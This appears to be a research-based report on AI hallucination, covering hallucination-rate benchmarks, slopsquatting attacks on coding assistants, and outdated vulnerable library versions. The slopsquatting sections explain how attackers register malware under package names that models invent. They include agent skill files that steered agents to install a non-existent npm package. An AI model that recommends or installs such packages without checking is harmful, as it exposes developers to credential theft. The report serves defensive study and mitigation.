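The hallucination rate is meant to capture what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

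### Current scores

In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* table with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

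Google's models have far lower rates, with Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon both at 4%. Carbon's high setting had a rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58% in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked ≈ below are calculated from the published ones and could be off by a few points.

| Model and setting | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
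|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈13% | ≈57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈4.6% | ≈7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | ≈21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ≈2% | ≈4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2's error rate is therefore 12%, 13% or 57%, depending on the denominator. Someone deciding whether to trust its answer to a question this hard needs the 13%, which is not one of the three official measures. The 57% matters more to a developer whose software runs a search whenever the model says it doesn't know. On most of the questions Fable 5.2 doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know, so the search never starts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates may suit such systems even if they know less.

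The hallucination rate is a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, but news reports sometimes present it as a share of all questions. For example, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also puts Carbon among the models with an accuracy of at least 45%, so its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of all questions. The same misreading would suggest that Fable 5.2 answered 57% of all questions wrongly, when the actual share was 12%.

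### How a better model can get a worse rate

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 10/20, or 50%. If its developer makes it more cautious and it also declines 20 questions it used to answer correctly, the rate falls to 10/40, or 25%, even though it gives fewer correct answers and just as many wrong ones. If the original model instead learns the answers to five of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 10/15, or 67%.

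LFM3-1.7B has the lowest hallucination rate in the current table after Carbon and Argon, at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more facts, so it probably achieves its low rate by declining most of the questions.

This quirk also affects the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it currently declines to answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. The model would score slightly lower overall despite knowing more and giving no new wrong answers. Measuring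 wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

The hallucination rate is still useful for comparing models that know about the same amount. When the test launched, GPT-5 at its high setting and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, which means GPT-5 guessed more often when it didn't know the answer.

### Progress since 2025

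Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, with a net score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its net score was negative because it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

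Within a year, many of the questions had become too easy to distinguish the best models. This is common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay hard for years become too easy within months. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Version 1.1 also uses a different grading model.

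Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. But most models score lower on version 1.1, so the new questions can't explain why the best net score rose from 4.8 to 67.

The leading developers improved in different ways. Google's models have evidently become much more willing to decline to answer. In its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which puts it at roughly 80% or higher. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. The questions have changed, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

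Of the questions Anthropic's leading model did not answer correctly in 2025, it gave wrong answers to about half rather than declining, and the proportion is no lower now. The improvement since then came mostly from higher accuracy, which rose from 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 79% for Fable 5.2 and left far fewer questions to get wrong.

Google's later model, Carbon, is slightly less cautious than Argon. Out of every 100 questions, Carbon at its high setting gives about 10 more correct answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, so roughly four in five of the extra answers are right.

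### How much a wrong answer should cost

Deducting one point for a wrong answer assumes that it does as much harm as a right answer does good. Jackson and colleagues call this penalty harsh and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point instead. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0.

For some uses, though, a penalty of 1 is too lenient. A penalty of 3 suits a user who wants an answer only when the model is more than 75% sure. With that penalty, the figures in the table give Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon scores between 42 and 44, and Opus 5.5 about 13. With a penalty of 9, the equivalent for 90%, Argon scores about 30 and Carbon about 17, while Fable 5.2 falls to about −30 and Opus 5.5 to about −90.

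These calculations assume the models would give the same answers under any penalty. Models told about a higher penalty would probably decline to answer more often, although those in Kalai and colleagues' experiments were still not nearly cautious enough. On these figures, Fable 5.2 is the best choice for someone who can check its answers. Argon is safer for someone who can't, even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

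### What short questions leave out

Every question in AA-Omniscience has one short answer, so the test doesn't measure how often a model includes false details in a long reply, as HalluHard does, or whether it declines questions that have no answer, as AbstentionBench does. All the original questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries. GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their style may have favored OpenAI's models.

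The test also provides little evidence about outdated answers. Jackson and colleagues used the latest versions of their sources where possible, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first made public in 2025. The grader would also mark an outdated answer incorrect, just like an invented one.

Another problem is that the test asks each question in only one way, and wording can affect the answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, looked for similar errors in language models. They repeated questions that a model had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings.

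If any of these attempts produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If every attempt failed and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (The semantic entropy researchers use "confabulation" differently, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily.)

The two types of error need different remedies. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions. Confabulations were the hardest to correct, even when the model received outside information. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate combines both types, so it can't show how many of Fable 5.2's wrong answers a simple rewording would fix.

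But Kim and colleagues' test for knowledge is lenient, because a single right answer is enough to pass. In the semantic-illusion group, the typical question got a right answer in only 13% to 17% of its rewordings. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a model could easily reach that level by guessing.

Kim and colleagues also reviewed 91 papers from major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and most did not separate such errors from expressions of uncertainty. AA-Omniscience makes this distinction better because it counts wrong answers and declined questions separately.

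### Easy questions and repeated attempts

In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that net scores hardly changed. But a model could get the same net score each time while getting different questions right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, measures this kind of inconsistency on easy tasks. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 prompts six times, without tools. The prompts form 136 families of four similar tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The main score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each task in a family four times.

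If the model gets a task right in c of six attempts, the chance that four of the six, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The family's score is the product of these chances across its four tasks. One mistake in six attempts at a single task lowers that task's chance to 5/15, so the whole family scores at most a third.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single attempts correct and a main score of 92.4%. Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, came ninth, with 93.4% and 73.7%. On average, about half of the shortfall in the main score came from tasks that a model failed all six times and half from tasks that it sometimes got right, a difference that doesn't show up when each question is asked only once.

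These scores don't show how often models fail at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, correctly answering 90.8% of the original prompts, one from each family.

The exam also tests little factual recall. Errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In another 8%, the model gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise, much as people do when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark.

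Kelly and colleagues also had a model check whether the failed responses expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of the cases examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. When a second model did the check, the rates were lower but the companies ranked in the same order. Nobody checked the correct responses, so Anthropic's models may simply hedge more in general. Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience but seldom expressed doubt about their mistakes here. A model that readily declines obscure factual questions may therefore still be overconfident about what a picture shows.

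## Invented software packages as a security risk

In the earlier example, a coding assistant recommended the non-existent package pandas-pro, and the developer lost a few minutes to an error message. The error appeared only because nobody had published a package under that name. Python programmers install packages from the public registry PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first uploads. If an attacker publishes malware as pandas-pro, the assistant's install command will install it on the developer's machine.

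Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. A slopsquatter asks a model ordinary programming questions, notes which packages in its answers don't exist, and registers malware under those names. Later, a developer asks the model something similar, gets one of those names and installs the package. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, so the malware can steal passwords and access keys before the developer uses the package.

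*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a test that the security researcher Bar Lanyado ran in early 2024. Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Lanyado then published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. By then the name also appeared outside model answers. According to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

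### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) made the first large measurement of invented packages. The researchers gave 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 about 19,000 programming questions per language. Half came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages were needed, once for its own code and once for the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package registries' January 2024 lists.

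The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The invented references included 205,474 different names, but registering one helps an attacker only if a model produces it again. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

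The invented names that recur are the ones useful to an attacker, and they are also the hardest to catch by repeating the question. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which withholds an answer if two attempts disagree, would stop many one-off names but miss the ones a model repeats. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens slightly raised the rate of invention, so the sampling of improbable tokens does not fully explain these names.

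Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by just one of the 16 models. Few were simple misspellings. Among the invented Python names, 13.4% were within two single-character edits of a real package, while nearly half were at least six edits away, and 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had since deleted, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected many.

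### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the resulting paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), is from November 2026 and replaces all the earlier figures.

| Model | Invented packages, share of package mentions | Answers containing an invented package, share of all answers |
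|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five by the first measure and the best by the second. The main reason is that it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

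All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so the commercial models seem to have improved little in two years. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, no longer stands out. But the comparison with 2024 is loose, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers.

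The result also doesn't extend to small models that people run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight smaller models in four programming languages. One DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of the Python packages it named and 44.8% of the packages it named for Rust, a less common language.

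### Separating inventions from correct code

Counts of invented packages can easily be too high, because the name used in code can differ from the name used to install the package. For example, a Python program loads the image-processing package opencv-python with the line "import cv2". A count that treats cv2 as a package name may record an error in correct code.

Churilov removed file paths, template placeholders and names that the registries would reject, as well as names that appeared only in import statements and that a published mapping links to a real package. In November 2026, Churilov looked up the remaining names on the live registries, using two separate services for each registry and repeating the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it.

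If a package existed by then, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer. If the package was newer than the answer, the model had invented it and someone had registered it since; otherwise, it was not an invention.

These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions Churilov removed were correct import names.

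All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. A malicious package published under one of these names could reach users of models from four companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far.

Attackers can register only some of the 104 names. Four of the JavaScript names begin with @ember/, a prefix only the Ember project can use. Socket, a security company, judged that attackers could register the other 12. PyPI's security team reported that its rules left 41 Python names open to registration on an earlier, longer version of the list. Nobody has repeated that assessment for the current version.

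### What the replication leaves out

The five models worked without tools, so they could not check a package registry. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and ran the two Claude models without extended thinking. All the developers have since released newer models. A current coding agent with registry access could do much better, but Churilov's figures don't measure how much better.

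Live lookups helped in an older test. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to models from 2024 and 2025, then gave coding agents the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models. The Cursor editor invented even fewer when Park connected it to web search and current documentation, although it occasionally suggested a JavaScript package name for Python.

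The 2026 rates are probably too low because the questions are old. Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The questions also cover little about recent libraries, and all 16 of the earlier models invented more packages on questions about topics that had become popular within the past year.

The rate of invented packages depends even more on the type of question, so no single percentage describes how often a developer will encounter one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run locally and found rates of 0–10% on routine coding and 40–73% on prompts designed to elicit false names.

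### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI and Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day, the list was accidentally published in the study's public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. This made it possible to check whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, or 1.1%. The rate was almost the same for the shared names, which had been public (1 of 104), as for the rest (24 of 2,178). This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe, because the study could reliably detect only a large rise, from 1% to about 10.5%. It's also unclear whether any attacker saw the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

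One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Security researchers also register such names to keep attackers out, so registration alone doesn't show bad intent.

If the invented names that someone registered within six months come up about as often as other invented names, they would make up four to six in every 10,000 package mentions. An attacker would pick names that come up often, so the risk from a deliberate campaign could be higher. Churilov estimates that collecting the answers cost about $1,160, which a criminal group could afford.

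The models also suggested at least 23 package names that attackers had used for malware. Thirteen were on npm, where the registry's own placeholder occupied them by the time the models suggested them. The other ten were on PyPI, which has removed the packages. The attackers may not have got the names from a model, since they could have chosen them as likely typing errors.

### The react-codeshift episode

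An invented name can also spread without any model repeating it. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Skills are text files with instructions for AI agents. At least two told the agent to run "npx react-codeshift", a command to download and run an npm package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

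Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, came across the name while searching for unclaimed packages and registered it on 14 January 2026. By then it was in 237 repositories. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced them all to the original commit. About 100 were direct copies of its repository, one user had pasted the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

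Eriksen's package was empty, so it harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because mirrors and security scanners fetch every new package. Downloads of an unused package then usually stop, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. This is the most likely explanation, although download counts don't identify who is downloading and the published figures cover only the first few days.

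The 237 repositories all contained copies of a single mistake, and none was a prominent project, so the episode was smaller than it sounds. But neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov measured this route, in which a model invents a name once and people and agents then copy it from a file.

A second model may not catch an invented package. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of the 17 models tested treated dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist, as real when asked for help with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described another non-existent package, @secure-io/sanitize, as a Microsoft product. A developer who believes that has little reason to check the registry.

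An unclaimed name in an agent's instructions is dangerous but not necessarily a hallucination, because people also write down names that nobody has registered. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes starting to look for such names after the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, included an instruction to run a package that did not exist. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported unclaimed references on 120 web domains, in files that site owners write for AI systems.

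### Documented and feared harm

PhantomRaven is a malware campaign that security companies often link to slopsquatting. In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages that stole GitHub credentials and other access keys from developers' machines. The packages had been downloaded more than 86,000 times. Endor Labs' *The Return of PhantomRaven* later identified 88 more packages in three new waves. According to unconfirmed claims, these later packages were part of a security researcher's experiment.

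The malware is well documented, but Koi Security only infers its connection to language models from the packages' names. One of the packages was called unused-imports, a plausible shortening of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a model might well suggest it. A person could shorten the name in the same way, though, and Koi Security published no test in which a model recommended any of the packages. It also says victims installed them on AI recommendations, but doesn't explain how it knows this. Durnas, whose company tracks the same malware, is more careful and says nobody can prove what the attackers intended.

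Researchers have also demonstrated attacks of this kind. In July 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reported one in which popular AI assistants ran the researchers' code. This shows that the attack is feasible, but not that criminals use it.

Each step of the attack has therefore happened in at least one case. Models repeat invented names, people and probably agents install packages published under those names, and malware has appeared under at least one of them. None of these accounts identifies a victim who installed malware because a model had invented its name. Such a case would be hard to recognise because an install log lists the package but not where the developer got the name. The harm so far looks small next to that from ordinary malware on the registries, but it could grow quickly if agents install packages without asking.

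### Checking that the package exists

The usual advice is to look a package up on the registry before installing it. This catches an invented name such as pandas-pro only while nobody has registered it. Once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds a package, so it no longer reveals the problem. *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter article by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) on their study, adds that attackers can write convincing documentation and build a fake project page, which may fool even a developer who looks further.

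The check can also fail without an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu give as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package for that is tabula-py, whereas tabula formats text tables and was last released in 2012. Schipper also reports that half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged as invented were already registered, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

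Sometimes a name that isn't on the registry is correct. Code for the Ember framework can import @ember/service, which comes with the ember-source package and has no registry entry of its own. When Schipper checked the 34 package names coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026, the only one missing from the registries was a tool Schipper had written and never published. Developers may learn to ignore a tool that raises false alarms like these.

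It is more informative to check who published a package and when, and whether that fits the project it claims to belong to. Raj and Sahu automate part of this with a detector that first checks whether the package exists, then passes ten features of its name and registry record to a classifier trained to spot suspicious packages. With this pipeline, 76% of runs produced code without an invented package.

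### Allow-lists, training and registry rules

An allow-list permits only approved packages, so the protection it gives depends on how packages are added. A list that copies the registry automatically will include the attacker's package as soon as it appears. A company that approves each package itself avoids this, but has to keep the list up to date and will sometimes block a useful new library. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies a similar restriction while the model is writing, so the model can't produce a package name outside the permitted set. That can eliminate invented names, but the model may still name a real package that is malicious or wrong for the task.

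Training can also reduce how often models invent packages. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model on the valid answers collected in their main experiment. This cut its share of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Asking the model to check its own suggestions only reduced the rate of invented packages to 13.0%, and supplying real package names with the question, a form of retrieval, reduced it to 12.2%. Training methods that use the registry to decide which names are valid have the same weakness as the existence check, because they treat an invented name as correct if an attacker has already registered it.

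Registries can refuse or reserve dangerous names. npm blocks new names that are too similar to existing ones, a rule it introduced against typosquatting. The rule doesn't stop invented names that resemble no real package, but it may be more useful against names that several models share, since 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names are a single edit away from a registered package. PyPI's rules had already blocked more than half of the Python names that Churilov reported to it.

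A registry could also register placeholders for the remaining names, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. That is feasible for a hundred shared names but much harder for the 205,474 that Spracklen and colleagues collected, and new models may invent different names.

Developers can also limit the damage when a bad name gets through. Durnas recommends treating an agent's ability to install packages as a special permission, and Spracklen and colleagues want a person to approve every new package. They also recommend pinning, which records a cryptographic fingerprint of each package file so that later installs accept only that file. Pinning protects against later tampering but not a package that was malicious from the start. It can also keep a project on an old version of a genuine package long after the maintainers have found a security hole in it.

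## Outdated answers: vulnerable library versions and superseded guidance

A model can make a project insecure by choosing an old version of a real package. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes sensible Python code using the cryptography library and notes beside the import that the version is 41.0.3. That version installs without an error but has seven entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. Looking the package up on the registry, which is the usual advice for catching invented names, would not reveal the problem.

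### Ten models and 1,000 programming tasks

To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Stack Overflow questions posted between 2020 and the start of 2026. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote code for every question under two prompts. One prompt asked for a comment beside each import giving the library's version, and the other asked for a requirements file, which lists the packages for Python's installer to fetch.

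The format largely determined whether the models named a version. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95% of library mentions in the comment format but only 6% in requirements files, where it mostly listed only library names. When a library has no version listed, the installer fetches the newest release it can.

In the comment format, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one library version with a known CVE. Of the vulnerable versions, 63% to 75% were rated high or critical in severity.

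These percentages are shares of all 1,000 tasks, and they include versions that no model chose. When a model didn't specify a version, Wang and colleagues filled in the newest release as of February 2026. They probably filled in most instances of Django 6.0.1, the vulnerable version they counted most often, because Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs listed for nine of the ten models.

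Comparing GPT-5.4's two runs gives a rough idea of how much the old versions add to the share of tasks involving a known vulnerability. That share was 28.1% with requirements files, where nearly every library defaulted to its newest release, and 46.2% with the versions GPT-5.4 named in comments.

The benchmark also includes only libraries that have had at least one recorded vulnerability, so the rates for Python code in general would be lower. A program that uses a vulnerable library may never call the faulty part. Wang and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what an attacker could exploit.

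### Why models choose old versions

Security holes found after a model's training ended explain only a minority of its vulnerable recommendations. Wang and colleagues listed the distinct CVEs that affected the library versions each model recommended, and compared their publication dates with the model's knowledge cutoff. Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the CVEs were already public before the cutoff.

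The versions were old even relative to the training data. Depending on the model, the median version named came out 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff (about 16 months for GPT-5.4). The models also tended to name the same few releases. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions they gave were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to older versions appearing more often in the training text. By the cutoff, a version released two years earlier has appeared in two years' worth of tutorials, forum answers and project files, while one released a month earlier has hardly appeared at all. A model that writes the most probable continuation will therefore give the older version number. Moving the cutoff forward by a year adds some text about newer versions, but also another year of pages that repeat the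 old ones.

A model can suggest a vulnerable library version even when its training data includes the vulnerability reports. A security advisory typically gives a range of affected versions, while a tutorial gives one version and doesn't mention vulnerabilities. To avoid an affected version, the model would have to connect the two while writing an import line.

The exact lags are less certain than the general pattern. Six of the ten cutoffs came from asking the models, a method that Pęzik and colleagues found could be wrong by a year or more. Kimi K2.5 has the shortest lag, nine months, because it gave its cutoff as April 2024. But Pęzik and colleagues found knowledge of events up to January 2025 in its predecessor, Kimi K2. If K2.5's knowledge extends at least as far, its lag is 18 months or more. This would explain why it named so many versions released after its supposed cutoff. Wang and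 colleagues interpret those answers as guesses at future version numbers.

Three-quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022, and some presumably contain code from that time, so the questions may also have encouraged old answers. But the shared preference for particular releases is hard to explain without the training text.

Of the 1,289 different vulnerable versions in the study, only 63 had a release without known CVEs in the same major series (for example, another 4.x release for someone using 4.2). For the rest, a developer would have to move to a different major version, which may require code changes.

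### Versions that do not install

Old library versions also break programs. Wang and colleagues installed the libraries for each task in a clean Python 3.12 environment and ran a type checker, which looks for mismatches between code and the libraries it calls. In the comment format, 19.7% to 63.2% of tasks passed, depending on the model.

They then used 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark with tests for each task. GPT-5.4's code passed the tests on 48.6% of tasks, but the other nine models scored below 20%. Most of their programs stopped before any test could run, typically because a library would not install.

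One reason is that many older packages need the distutils module, which Python 3.12 no longer includes. On Python 3.10, which still has it, 90.8% of DeepSeek V3.2's BigCodeBench programs installed and passed the type checker, compared with 34.2% on 3.12.

About 11% of the library mentions in the comment format couldn't be matched to a published release, mostly because the models had invented the version number. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, although that library's releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

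To check whether the library versions rather than the code caused the failures, Wang and colleagues took tasks where installation had failed and, without changing the code, replaced the failing version with one up to three releases older or newer. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, and a wider search might have fixed more.

### Safety instructions and supplied versions

Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the comment-format prompt. In the first, they told the model to avoid versions with known CVEs. In the second, which they call version anchoring, they supplied a version for each library the task needed. Software outside the model chose the newest release with no known CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. In the third, they supplied these versions along with descriptions of the libraries' functions.

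The table shows the results of the first two changes for five of the ten models. The vulnerability figures are shares of the PinTrace tasks, and the test figures are shares of the BigCodeBench tasks.

| Model | Vulnerable: ordinary prompt | Vulnerable: safety instruction | Vulnerable: supplied versions | Passed tests: ordinary prompt | Passed tests: safety instruction | Passed tests: supplied versions |
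|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 7.9% | 32.4% |

The safety instruction hardly affected security. It lowered the share of vulnerable tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points for any of the ten models, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share by 4.3 points. It also made Claude's code run successfully more often, so it evidently changed the output but did not lead the model to choose safe versions.

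Supplying the versions worked much better, cutting the share of vulnerable tasks to between 10.9% and 27.6% across the ten models. It also improved the test results of every model except GPT-5.4, whose own versions had caused few installation failures. Judging by the published percentages, this condition covered only 630 of the 724 BigCodeBench tasks. But even if the missing 94 had all failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have passed about 40%, compared with 7.3% before. Adding the function descriptions changed little and made the results slightly worse for some models.

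Some vulnerabilities remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release free of known CVEs, and because the models imported libraries that were not on the list. The list and the scoring also used the same February 2026 vulnerability database. The experiment therefore shows that models will use the versions they receive, but a real list would need constant updating as researchers find new vulnerabilities.

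### Coding agents in real projects

PinTrace's figures don't apply directly to agents working in an existing project, where most libraries already have a version. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to software projects. Only 1.3% of these changes added a new library, and the agents specified a version in 75% of those cases.

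*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that agents picked a version with an already known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for humans. When agents did so, a patched version was often available. The agents' rate is far below PinTrace's rates, partly because PinTrace counts whole tasks and includes only libraries with a history of vulnerabilities.

An agent's tools can enforce rules that the model might ignore in a prompt. *YUL* (2026) describes a check that looks up each library on its registry when an agent tries to add it. If the version is out of date, the check blocks the change and returns the latest version number. This should prevent outdated versions, but the newest release can also have known vulnerabilities, as GPT-5.4's requirements files showed, so checking a vulnerability database as well would be safer.

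### Different cutoffs for different subjects

The lag in version numbers resembles the gap that *Dated Data* found between models' stated cutoffs and their effective cutoffs for particular resources. The study estimated effective cutoffs by checking which dated version of the same documents a model predicted best.

A model's knowledge may also end gradually. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) grouped questions about clinical guidelines by the year of the latest revision. Accuracy was steadily lower for more recent revisions, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text because other documents have had less time to cite them. This matches Wang and colleagues' explanation for software versions.

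Tests based on news events do find sudden drops, but these can be hard to interpret. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, at least 13 models from nine developers, including Claude Sonnet 4, do noticeably worse starting with events from February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all changed their data collection in the same month. They may have relied on the same web data, or the test's questions may get harder at that point. Either way, Claude Sonnet 4's first drop is weaker evidence of Anthropic's own training schedule than it would be if other developers' models didn't share it.

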